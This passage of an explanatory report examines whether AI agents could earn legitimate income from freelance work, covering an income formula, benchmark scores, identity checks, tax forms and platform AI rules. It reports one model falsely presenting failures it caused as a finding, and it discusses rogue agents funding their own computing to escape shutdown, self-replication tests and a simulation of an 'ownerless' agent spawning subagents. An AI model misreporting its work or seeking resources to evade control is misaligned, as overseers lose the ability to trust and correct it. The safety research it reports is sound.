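# AI agents earning money from legitimate online work and services

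## What an agent needs in order to sell its work

An AI agent is a language model with tools, a memory and a goal, which carries out many steps without a person prompting each one. Agents can write software, edit text, search the web and fill in forms. People already pay others to do this work online, so an agent could in principle earn money by doing it too. It might take jobs on a freelance platform (a website that connects clients with independent workers and handles the payment), report software flaws to companies that offer rewards for them, publish books or videos, or do small tasks on open markets that pay in cryptocurrency. How much such an agent earns matters to businesses, and also to researchers who study the risks of AI, who want to know whether an agent outside anyone's control could support itself by honest work and how quickly, if ever, it would become rich.

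An agent is a language model connected to a second program, called the scaffolding. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four early agents this way from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The scaffolding sends the model a description of the goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model writes its next action, and the scaffolding carries it out on a computer, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model gets stuck or reports that it has finished. Each turn of the loop adds to the inference cost, which is the price of the computing the model uses.

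### Who is selling

An agent normally has an operator, the person or company that runs it and answers for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes today's ordinary agent as dependent on a human sponsor who supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can end the agent's work at any moment by stopping the process or withdrawing the passwords. A rogue agent acts for its own ends and has no operator who controls it. Many arrangements fall between these two, but three cases cover most of them for the purpose of selling work.

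In the first arrangement, an agent works openly for an operator. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, the website of a small experiment, describes a clear example. A human opened the accounts, including the banking ones that an AI cannot legally open, gave the agent a prepaid card with $100 on it and left it to run the business. The agent chose a product (a $39 guide to running an agent in the same way), set the price and looked for customers, with a target of $10,000 in 60 days. Its rules forbid fake reviews, invented personas and pretending that a human is doing the work. The site calls the AI its "operator", but here the word means the human who opened the accounts, because that is the person a bank or an unhappy customer could pursue.

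In the second case, a person sells an agent's work as their own. The client sees a freelancer with a real name and perhaps a long record of good reviews, but the agent does some or all of the job. The account will pass a platform's check that it belongs to a real person. This person is also an operator, since they answer for the result. The difference from the first case is what the client knows.

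The third case is the agent with no operator. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, meaning one that covers its own costs, copies itself to new machines and adapts its methods without human help. People have built approximations. The developer Sigil Wen announced one called Automaton in February 2026. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, it starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to pay all its running costs and stops when the balance reaches zero. It may build products, launch websites or sell services, and it can use a surplus to start a copy of itself.

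The independence of such a system is open to dispute. In Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the models behind these supposedly sovereign agents run at large centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good objection, because even an agent with no employer depends on the company that rents it a model, and that company can cut it off.

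OhmyNews' Korean opinion piece *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* describes a cruder simulation. A developer who goes by Vechen told several AI models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By his account, one of them opened a wallet, started about 40 subordinate agents and won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours. The piece includes no independent confirmation. Vechen had also connected the model to his own software, which lets an agent schedule its own sessions and rewrite its own code, so much of its independence came from him. In both projects a person designed the set-up and switched it on, so they resemble the third case but don't fully match it.

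### Why safety researchers ask about earnings

Agents' earnings are of interest because money can buy computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, compares computing power to food because an agent needs it to run. But a person can only eat so much, while an agent with more computing can run more copies of itself, take more steps of reasoning and keep a larger memory. People can end an agent by cutting off its computing, but that would not work on an agent that earned enough to buy its own.

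This is why discussions of loss of control mention income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the abilities researchers should assess, along with evading oversight and conducting cyber attacks.

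Kinniment and colleagues at the research group METR made the first well-known attempt to test for such abilities, which they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has them to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. Their four agents attempted 12 tasks that the researchers thought easier than doing all this, and completed only the easiest. None of the tasks was a paid job. The closest was setting up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments, which no agent managed. One created a wallet but repeatedly failed to work out how to access the credentials. The agents used models from early 2023, so the result is now of historical interest.

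RepliBench, a newer benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into component skills and tests each in simplified form. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. At the time, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen none try to replicate unprompted. The report only covers models released by October 2025, so current models may well score higher.

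The example tasks the institute names involve getting access to financial services and buying computing power. Neither includes a client who compares proposals and decides whether the finished work is worth paying for, so the 60% doesn't measure an agent's ability to earn money.

### What counts as legitimate

METR's 2023 definition includes making money "through freelance work or cybercrime". The two are interchangeable for its purpose because either would pay for computing, but only freelance work is legitimate, and the more alarming estimates tend to rest on cybercrime. In part of a November 2024 post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, METR reports that its researchers at first expected rogue agents to struggle for revenue, then changed their minds. Their example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to trick a company into sending a payment.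 METR calculates that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. That estimate may be right, but it is very weak evidence of what agents could earn from freelancing, which requires a client who looks at the work and is satisfied with it, whereas fraud requires only one mistake from the victim.

Legitimate labour income is payment for work that the seller's side really did and the buyer accepted. It excludes theft, fraud and gifts. It also excludes trading profits, even legal ones, because nobody is buying work. Excluding trading profits rules out much of the money that existing agents with wallets have made. Qu and colleagues observe that most of these agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrencies whose price depends on little besides their popularity.

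An agent that sells sound work under a false identity is a borderline case. The name on its account may be invented, or may belong to someone who has nothing to do with the job. If the client is satisfied and pays, the payment still meets the definition above, since the client got what they ordered. But the client was misled about who they were hiring, and the platform admitted the seller on false information. Whether a court would call this fraud probably depends on the country and on how much the seller's identity mattered to the sale.

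This grey case needs its own category because a rogue agent could hardly avoid it. Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and instead hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. An agent with no operator therefore has no name to give. It could sell with complete honesty only on markets that don't ask for a name, and would have to lie or stay away from the rest. The second case, in which a person passes off an agent's work as their own, is less serious. That person conceals the tool, and may break a contract by doing so, but there is a real person behind the account.

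### The steps of a sale

Freelance work shows the full sequence most clearly. Every sale passes through six steps.

1. Account. The seller registers with a platform and agrees to its terms, which may require proof of identity.
2. Offer. The seller finds a suitable job and sends the client a proposal with a price.
3. Job won. The client chooses this seller over the others who applied.
4. Work done. The seller produces what the client asked for.
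5. Work accepted. The client inspects the result and approves it, asks for changes or refuses it.
6. Payout. The platform deducts its fee and sends the rest to a bank account or wallet that the seller controls.

Other kinds of income also require an account and a payout, but the other steps can change order or disappear. Someone who hunts for software flaws does the work first and offers it afterwards, without having to win a client beforehand. A writer who lives on advertising never sends a proposal, and the platform that shares the revenue takes the place of the client. Qu and colleagues cite one man's report on LinkedIn that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

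Most tests of AI models concern the fourth step, doing the work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, also covers the next step, whether the result is good enough to accept. The steps at either end of the sequence depend much less on skill. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, and for most tasks the researchers supplied the credentials. In Running Unattended, a human also handled this part. Wen claims that permission has replaced intelligence as the bottleneck, because the internet is built on the assumption that users are human. He was promoting a product meant to remove that bottleneck, so his ranking should be treated with some caution, but the obstacle is real. Qu and colleagues likewise expect an agent without a natural person's identity to have serious trouble with ordinary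 banks. They add that even an agent with its own money remains tied to a particular host or to an account that requires an identity. Anyone who can shut down that host or close that account can therefore disable the agent.

### The income formula

A short formula turns these steps into a sum of money:

monthly net income = B·w·a·P·(1 − f) − B·b − B·w·C

The letters have the following meanings.

- B is the number of proposals that the seller sends in a month.
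- w is the share of those proposals that win a job.
- a is the share of the jobs won in which the client accepts the work.
- P is the price of a job.
- f is the share of the price that the platform keeps as its fee.
- b is the cost of one proposal, including any charge by the platform and the inference cost of finding the job and writing the text.
- C is the inference cost of doing one job.

The first term is revenue. Out of B proposals, B·w turn into jobs, and the client accepts the work in B·w·a of them. The client pays P for each accepted job, and the seller keeps a fraction 1 − f of that. The second term is the cost of all proposals, successful or not. The third is the cost of doing all the jobs won. It doesn't include a because the agent has already used the computing by the time a client rejects the work.

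Qu and colleagues state a similar condition in more general terms. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs for inference, external tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their version covers costs more completely. In the formula above, C should include the tools and retries for a job, and fixed expenses such as a rented server should be subtracted separately. The formula's advantage is that it breaks revenue down into the separate things that have to go right.

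Some consequences follow before any numbers go in. Dividing the formula by B gives the expected gain from a single proposal:

w·[a·P·(1 − f) − C] − b

The part in square brackets is what an average job is worth once the seller has won it. If it is negative, because clients reject too much of the work or the price is too low for the computing involved, winning more jobs increases the loss. If it is positive, the seller still has to win often enough to cover the cost of the proposals that fail. The lowest win rate that breaks even is b divided by the bracket. If w is zero, C drops out and the seller loses B·b that month, however cheap its inference is.

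The formula also makes growth look easier than it is. It implies that, with everything else fixed, doubling the number of proposals always doubles income. But a platform may restrict B, and a crowd of new sellers will tend to push down both w and P. The formula also leaves out the first and last steps of a sale, the account and the payout, because they are closer to pass-or-fail conditions than to rates. If a platform closes the account before it pays out, the agent loses the revenue but still bears the costs.

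An agent has to pay for proposals and computing before it receives its first payout, and this timing matters most for an agent with no operator. An operator can cover a bad month by adding money. A rogue agent would have to start with enough money to last until its first client paid, and a long enough run of losing months after that would leave it unable to pay for the computing it runs on.

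## Whether agents' work meets a paying client's standard

The best evidence on *a*, the acceptance rate in the income formula, comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that the best agent at the time met a freelance client's standard on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, about a year later, the best reported score was 41.3%.

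### How the Remote Labor Index works

The benchmark is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. Its makers advertised on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and paid 358 freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers, who averaged 89 jobs and 2,341 working hours on the platform, supplied 550 projects. The researchers added some digital work from elsewhere, removed projects that were incomplete or impossible to grade, and kept 240. The median time a professional took to complete a project was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $600. The total price of all 240 was $143,991.

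Each project consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief, the input files and a list of file formats the judges can open, and works alone until it hands in a result. Three human judges then independently compare the agent's files with the professional's and rate the agent's work, and the majority decides. The lowest of the three ratings means a reasonable client would refuse the work, the middle one means the client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the highest means it is also better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the two higher ratings.

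Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They told judges to overlook an agent's minor flaws if the professional's version shared them. Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes comparing work that took days, since most early failures were obvious. The researchers rechecked every success, and two of them judged 50 random projects again and found no failures that should have passed. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the first panel had 40 judges.

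These checks date from when agents failed nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less and need more time as agents' work came closer in quality to the professionals' work, so the recent scores may be less precise than the early ones.

### The scores so far

| Result reported | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
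| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Manus is a commercial agent product. The last column is calculated from the percentages. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the July score as 16.1%, because the first announcement came when 22 projects had not yet run. Failing all 22 would have lowered the agent's score to 14.6%, but it seems to have succeeded on about three.

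The November score is less certain than the others because it comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reproduces the leaderboard's top five as of 10 November. The makers' own page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, confirms the series only up to 23 July, when it listed Fable 5 in first place with 15.80%. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* takes its scores from the makers' leaderboards, so it isn't an independent check.

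There is some internal evidence that the Dutch figures are genuine. A score on 240 projects can only take certain values, about 0.42 percentage points apart, and all five numbers in the article match one of them, which would be unlikely if they were invented or garbled. The 41.3% is probably right, but neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale AI has published it in a form that anyone can check.

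Claude Opus 5.5 is second in that top five with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini Argon 4 with 17.1%. An agent running on any of these four models would therefore fail about four projects in five. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is very large for consecutive versions of the same model. It could reflect a better model, a more generous set-up or both. Welingelichte Kringen reports that each project had a 24-hour limit and a budget, but doesn't give the size of the budget.

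According to the same article, the Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. The published numbers fit that claim well, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in a little over a year. But the score can double only once more without passing 100%, so the growth has to slow soon.

### How much the set-up contributed

The makers changed the agents' tools and budgets between rounds, so the series doesn't measure the models alone. In the first round, each project had a $30 spending cap, but no run reached it, and the average run cost $2.34. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The agents worked on Linux, which doesn't run popular programs such as Photoshop, so they had to use weaker substitutes.

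By July, agents were being tested under much better conditions. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one. The researchers added a second agent to inspect the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until this critic approved it or the project's budget ran out, which was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

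Some of the rise surely comes from these changes, but they can't explain most of it. Brand and Burnham report that the makers had already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%. In July, with the critic and all the other improvements, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 6.3% and 8.3%. Fable 5 roughly doubled the better of these scores with a spending cap three times as high, but it also costs more per token (the unit of text AI companies charge for). The Center for AI Safety set both caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them, so a higher cap would have made little difference to the other two models.

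### Projects and dollars

The total value of the projects an agent completes depends on which ones it completes, as well as how many. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the first round, but these accounted for only about 1.2% of the total price ($1,720 of $143,991). Its six completed projects were worth an average of $287 each, less than half the average for the whole set. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Grok 4's were worth $858 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were worth $1,280. GPT-5 completed only four, worth $1,180 in total, more than Grok 4's five.

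Mazeika and colleagues credit an agent with whatever the human charged for the same project, but no client paid for the agent's work. A client who knew that software had done it might well offer less. The totals also leave out the cost of running the agent, which reduces the profit on each job.

There were so few successes that completing a single large project would have reversed the result, and the gap between agents' share of the projects and their share of the dollars has probably narrowed since. In July the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. Brand and Burnham note that the hours freelancers reported correlate well with what they were paid. These findings suggest that the July agents did about as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. If so, Fable 5's share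 of the dollars would have been fairly close to its 15.8% share of the projects.

The flat relation is surprising, because AI systems usually do worse on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports that by October the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight. Freelance projects come from many fields rather than one, and differences between kinds of work can outweigh differences in length. In the Center for AI Safety's examples, agents still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, though a skilled person does both quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. An agent choosing jobs can therefore predict its success better from the kind of work than from the price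 or the number of hours.

### Which work succeeds

In the first round, most successes involved sound, images, text or data. Mazeika and colleagues list sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* explains that agents are good at creating something new from a simple prompt but bad at editing existing material or following a precise brief with many steps. In one example, a jeweller's project required the agent to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. The agent ignored the supplied image and submitted two new pictures of rings that didn't match each other.

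The agents often failed in basic ways. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to the next. Some had more than one of these faults. One video was eight seconds long when the client had ordered eight minutes.

Newer models make less obvious mistakes. The Center for AI Safety describes Fable 5's attempt at a similar ring project as much better than earlier ones, though a close look shows that the prongs holding the stone are carelessly rounded. Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company was smoother than the older models' and kept better time with the voiceover. The researchers still judged that a client would not accept either project as finished work.

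It is unclear how Fable 5.2's 99 successes divide among types of work. Welingelichte Kringen names sound, images, reports and data retrieval as the strongest areas, but this list matches Scale AI's from 2025, when there were only a handful of successes. An agent that completes two in five projects must also be succeeding at work well outside those areas.

In one July failure, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model it supplied was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the picture did not show the design in the file. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid, but the payment would not count as legitimate labour income because the seller would not have done the work ordered.

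### Whether an agent can tell good work from bad

Freelancers can choose their jobs, so an agent that applied only for work it does well could have a much higher acceptance rate than its automation rate, which is measured across all 240 projects. It would need to identify which jobs it can do well and detect bad results before a client did.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added the critic. It also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the AI judge's strictness until it approved about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human judges' 3.3%. They then ran it on two models they had not used to adjust it.

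| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking relative progress. The Center for AI Safety says the judge overrated the models because judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. To catch the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes in it, and a judge that struggles with the software won't do that.

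The same figures give a rough idea of how well an agent could filter its own work. Suppose an agent running on GPT-5.5 delivered only the projects the AI judge approved. Even if the judge had approved every acceptable project, about 65% of its approvals would still be unacceptable work. The filter would help, since it could raise the share of acceptable work the agent delivers from 6% to at most 35%. For Opus 4.8, about 56% of approvals would be wrong under the same assumption. But the agent would run the filter after taking the job, and a client who receives nothing also has a reason to complain. Nobody has published the same comparison for Fable 5.2, which may be better at both doing and judging the work.

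### Office work and software

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce visual or audio work, which agents do less well than text. OpenAI's benchmarks cover other parts of the market. In *SWE-Lancer* (2025), Miserendino, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering. It was an early attempt to score models in dollars, and its results are now of historical interest because the models it tested are long out of date.

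OpenAI then moved beyond software with GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham describe them as mostly research and writing, such as preparing a quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's result with a professional's and pick the one they prefer or call it a tie. In December 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost. Buntz (2025) reported these figures in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* but warned that they were the vendor's own. By February 2026, the top score on GDPval was 74%, compared with 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

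The scores are too far apart for one number to describe whether agents' work is good enough to sell. An agent that wrote reports in early 2026 would have had much better prospects than one that made product animations. But some of the gap arises because experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, whereas clients had bought the projects in the Remote Labor Index. About 5% of GDPval's tasks also ask for a forecast or analysis as of a date now past, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

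OpenAI has since built a harder version for internal use, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. Without a starting score, this gain doesn't show how often the work would satisfy a client, and OpenAI both runs the test and sells the model.

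*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models in October on five kinds of task that Epoch AI's staff do, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But on every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements and miss the harder ones, so the remaining 35% probably accounts for more than 35% of the difficulty.

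One of the errors would be hard for a client to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A client without the expertise to notice would have accepted a report with a false conclusion, and might have been quite satisfied with it.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Hong (2026) again tested six models, including the two named in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 nonetheless scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The results may differ because employers' standards are stricter than freelance clients'. Another likely reason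 is that Epoch's tasks require a model to find out what the organisation wants, while the freelance briefs in the index already include this information.

### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham's main objection to tests of economic value is that the tasks are neatly specified, the model gets everything it needs at the start, and it has one attempt. They conclude that high scores would show that people can delegate pieces of work to AI, not that AI can replace whole jobs. They acknowledge that the objection is weaker for freelancing than for office work, because a freelancer usually joins a project with little background anyway. But it still partly applies to the Remote Labor Index, where the professional who did the job also supplied the brief, and the researchers checked that it contained enough information. Real clients are often vague, and a freelancer has to ask them for details.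 Agents in the first round weren't allowed to do this, since their instructions included the sentence "Do not ask any questions."

The choice of projects skews the automation rate in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, team projects, search-engine optimisation (work to raise a website's position in search results) and anything else that requires dealing with the client or waiting for a result. This probably makes agents look better than they would across the whole market. But they also left out content writing, because they judged that AI could already do many of those projects and that including them would reveal little, though these are the jobs a seller would want. The automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work that agents could do, and it may well be too low for an agent that specialises in text.

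Real clients also decide differently from the judges, who compare the agent's work with a professional's version of the same project, which a client never sees. Some clients would accept lower quality at a lower price, while others would refuse competent work because it wasn't what they had in mind. Clients can also ask for changes, and an agent that responds well to criticism could succeed on some of the projects it failed in the benchmark. The critic in the July round imitates this to a degree, but it works only from the brief, whereas a client may change their mind halfway through.

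None of these tests includes a dispute over payment or the work of finding a client. The evidence on finding clients comes from experiments in which agents had to find their own customers. The benchmarks help estimate *a* in the income formula, but not *w*, the share of proposals that win a job.

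## Platform rules, identity checks, tax forms and payouts

An agent that does acceptable work still needs an account through which clients can hire and pay it. On Upwork, the account holder must agree to a contract, prove their identity, file a tax form and supply a bank account or other destination for the money. An AI can't do any of these in its own name. A person who can do them may let an agent handle much of the rest, and Upwork has offered an official way to do so since August 2026.

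### Opening the account

Registration creates a contract between the seller and the platform. In a forum thread (Alec T, 2020), a user quoted Upwork's terms as requiring an account holder to be "either a legal entity or an individual who is 18 years or older". Upwork has since revised its terms, and the current version is dated 20 July 2026, according to *Upwork Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. But such requirements are common. For example, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* requires everyone who registers to declare that they are at least 18 and can bind themselves or their company to the agreement.

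Software can tick a box to accept these terms, but it isn't a legal actor, so the platform would have nobody to hold to them. A company could hold the account instead, but people normally set companies up and sign for them. The same problem arises with every job because, according to ConductAtlas, a contract between freelancer and client becomes binding under Upwork's July update when either side accepts an offer on the platform.

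Upwork may ask freelancers to verify their identity when they are new, apply for a job restricted to the United States or return after a suspension, or when its systems detect a mismatch or a risk. It also repeats the check periodically. If a freelancer doesn't respond within seven days, Upwork may put the account on hold.

Upwork can ask for a government-issued photo ID, then for a short video call or a selfie to confirm that the person on the ID is the one in the profile picture. It can also check a phone number and, for some jobs, the freelancer's location. Most people who submit clear, matching information are verified within minutes. An AI agent can't truthfully complete the ID and face checks because it has neither an ID nor a face.

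A freelancer who doesn't complete the check can't send proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings. Upwork deletes their active proposals without refunding the Connects (the credits freelancers spend on applications). It may also suspend the account and, in serious cases, return money to clients, so an agent could lose payment for work it had already done. Upwork permanently suspends anyone who deliberately uploads falsified documents, warns that doing so is a crime and may report the attempt.

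Fiverr, a marketplace where freelancers list services for clients to order, has similar rules. Its *Our Community Standards*, an undated page, bans fake names and photographs, false documents, and AI-generated images or video used to open or verify an account under a misleading identity. Each user may have only one account, besides a seat in a team account, so someone who wanted to run many agents as separate sellers would need other people to hold the extra accounts. Fiverr also forbids users to create a profile for someone else with their own personal details. That rule seems to cover a person who lends their name to an agent they don't control, although Fiverr probably wrote it with humans in mind.

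Upwork's help article and Fiverr's standards show what an agent would have to produce, but neither gives figures for how many false accounts get through or how many honest users fail.

### Tax forms

Upwork is an American company, so it requires a US tax form from every freelancer. Americans file Form W-9, individuals from other countries file Form W-8BEN, and companies from other countries file Form W-8BEN-E.

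According to Upwork's *Form W-9*, a freelancer completing the US tax form enters a legal name, a tax classification and a taxpayer number, then signs a certification electronically. The number can be a Social Security number, an employer identification number or an individual taxpayer number. If it is wrong, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) flags the error, and the freelancer has 15 days to correct it before Upwork starts withholding tax. Without a valid number, the freelancer can't withdraw any money.

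In a notice from about 2022, Upwork described withholding 30% of future earnings from freelancers abroad until they file the right form. In the income formula, this would have much the same effect as raising the platform's fee by 30 percentage points.

These requirements come from tax law, so a platform that wanted to accept autonomous agents couldn't waive them. The European Union's version, DAC7 (Council Directive 2021/514), requires platforms to collect each seller's name, address and taxpayer number, along with a date of birth for individuals or a registration number for companies, and to report the seller's earnings to a tax authority every year. If a seller still hasn't supplied the information after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must close the account or withhold payment. An AI has no date of birth or taxpayer number to report, and no country taxes it as a resident.

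### Getting the money out

A freelancer can add a withdrawal method only after filing the tax information. Upwork requires the name on the receiving account to match the verified name, including middle names, though it may make exceptions for common variations such as Bob for Robert. The bank or payment company may also reject a mismatched name. A new method takes three days to become active.

The identity document, tax information and withdrawal method must all carry the same name. This makes the system much stronger than three unrelated checks, because a seller needs one identity that a government, a tax authority and a payment company all recognise. In the Running Unattended experiment, the human operator supplied this identity.

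Even a verified seller has to wait for payment. According to Upwork's *Get Paid for Fixed-Price Contracts*, clients have 14 days to approve the work or request changes, and Upwork then holds the payment for five days to guard against fraud and chargebacks (payments that a client's bank reverses). The money therefore becomes available five to 19 days after delivery, or later if the client wants changes. On hourly contracts, Upwork bills each week from Monday to Sunday and releases the earnings ten days after the week ends, so freelancers wait ten to 16 days after doing the work. Freelancers with Top Rated status, which newcomers don't have, are paid five days sooner on eligible hourly contracts.

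These delays matter more to an agent than to most people. An agent might finish a job within hours and start another, but it would have to pay for two or three weeks of computing before its first payment arrived. Ten jobs would tie up about $23 at the average cost of $2.34 per project in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, but could tie up as much as $1,500 at the $150 cap that Fable 5 had in July.

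### What the platforms allow an agent to do

The platforms have separate rules for automated use of an account and for AI-made work. Upwork is strict about automated use but relaxed about AI-made work.

Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* defines a bot as any program, script or browser extension that automatically sends requests to the site, collects data, or acts faster or more often than a human could. Using one without permission can lead to a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block. Upwork may approve an API key for a stated purpose, but users still may not mass-send proposals or scrape data. The enforcement systems detect automated behaviour but can't determine intent, so a person can get a warning for installing an extension that refreshes a page on a timer. The article is undated and doesn't mention the connection for agents that Upwork launched in August,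 so parts of it may be out of date.

Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) announced that freelancers could use any tools, including generative AI, unless the client expressly restricted them. It recommended, but didn't require, that freelancers and clients discuss the tools they planned to use. Using AI to substantially improve a proposal or work counted as misrepresentation if the client had restricted AI or if its use violated someone else's rights.

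Upwork's terms of 10 September 2025 seem to restate its earlier rule on AI-generated work more than change it. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database, describes as new a ban on passing off AI-generated work as one's own. But the two situations it singles out, a client's ban on AI and a breach of someone else's rights, are the same two as in the 2023 post. It is less clear whether a freelancer misrepresents the work by saying nothing about AI to a client who never asked.

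Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, write that by 2025 Upwork had still not issued a formal platform-wide guideline on AI use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 post, unless they mean a guideline more detailed than a general permission. Their interviews and surveys of freelancers and clients show that the permission settled little. Freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only when a client asked, partly because they assumed clients could already tell. Nearly two-thirds of workers believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time. Clients rated their confidence in doing so at 3.11 out of 5, and the platforms gave them no tool for detecting it.

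Of the 145 clients surveyed in the study, about 81% encouraged some use of AI and 14% discouraged it entirely. But fewer than 5% wanted freelancers to automate the work completely. A client's general approval of AI is therefore poor evidence that they would approve of an agent doing the whole job.

Fiverr's guidelines, also undated, go further than Upwork's. They permit AI in every service category, but only to support the freelancer's skill and effort, not to replace them. Freelancers must refine the output for each client and are fully accountable for the result. Fiverr's *Community Standards* on AI-generated content also forbid delivering the same AI-made work to several clients. Freelancers don't have to list all their tools, and clients who want no AI are expected to say so.

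Under these rules, an agent that designed a logo with no contribution from the account holder would breach Fiverr's standard even if the client was happy with the logo. Upwork would probably allow the same sale if the client had set no restriction and the seller did not lie about the work. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Fiverr says it examines the freelancer's contribution when someone raises a concern after delivery. It then considers the quality of the work, what the client asked for and whether the result reflects "meaningful input" from the freelancer. If it finds deception or poor quality, it may cancel the order, refund the client and permanently suspend the seller.

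Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans workers from using bots or scripts to complete tasks, because customers are paying for human judgement.

### Upwork's connection for agents

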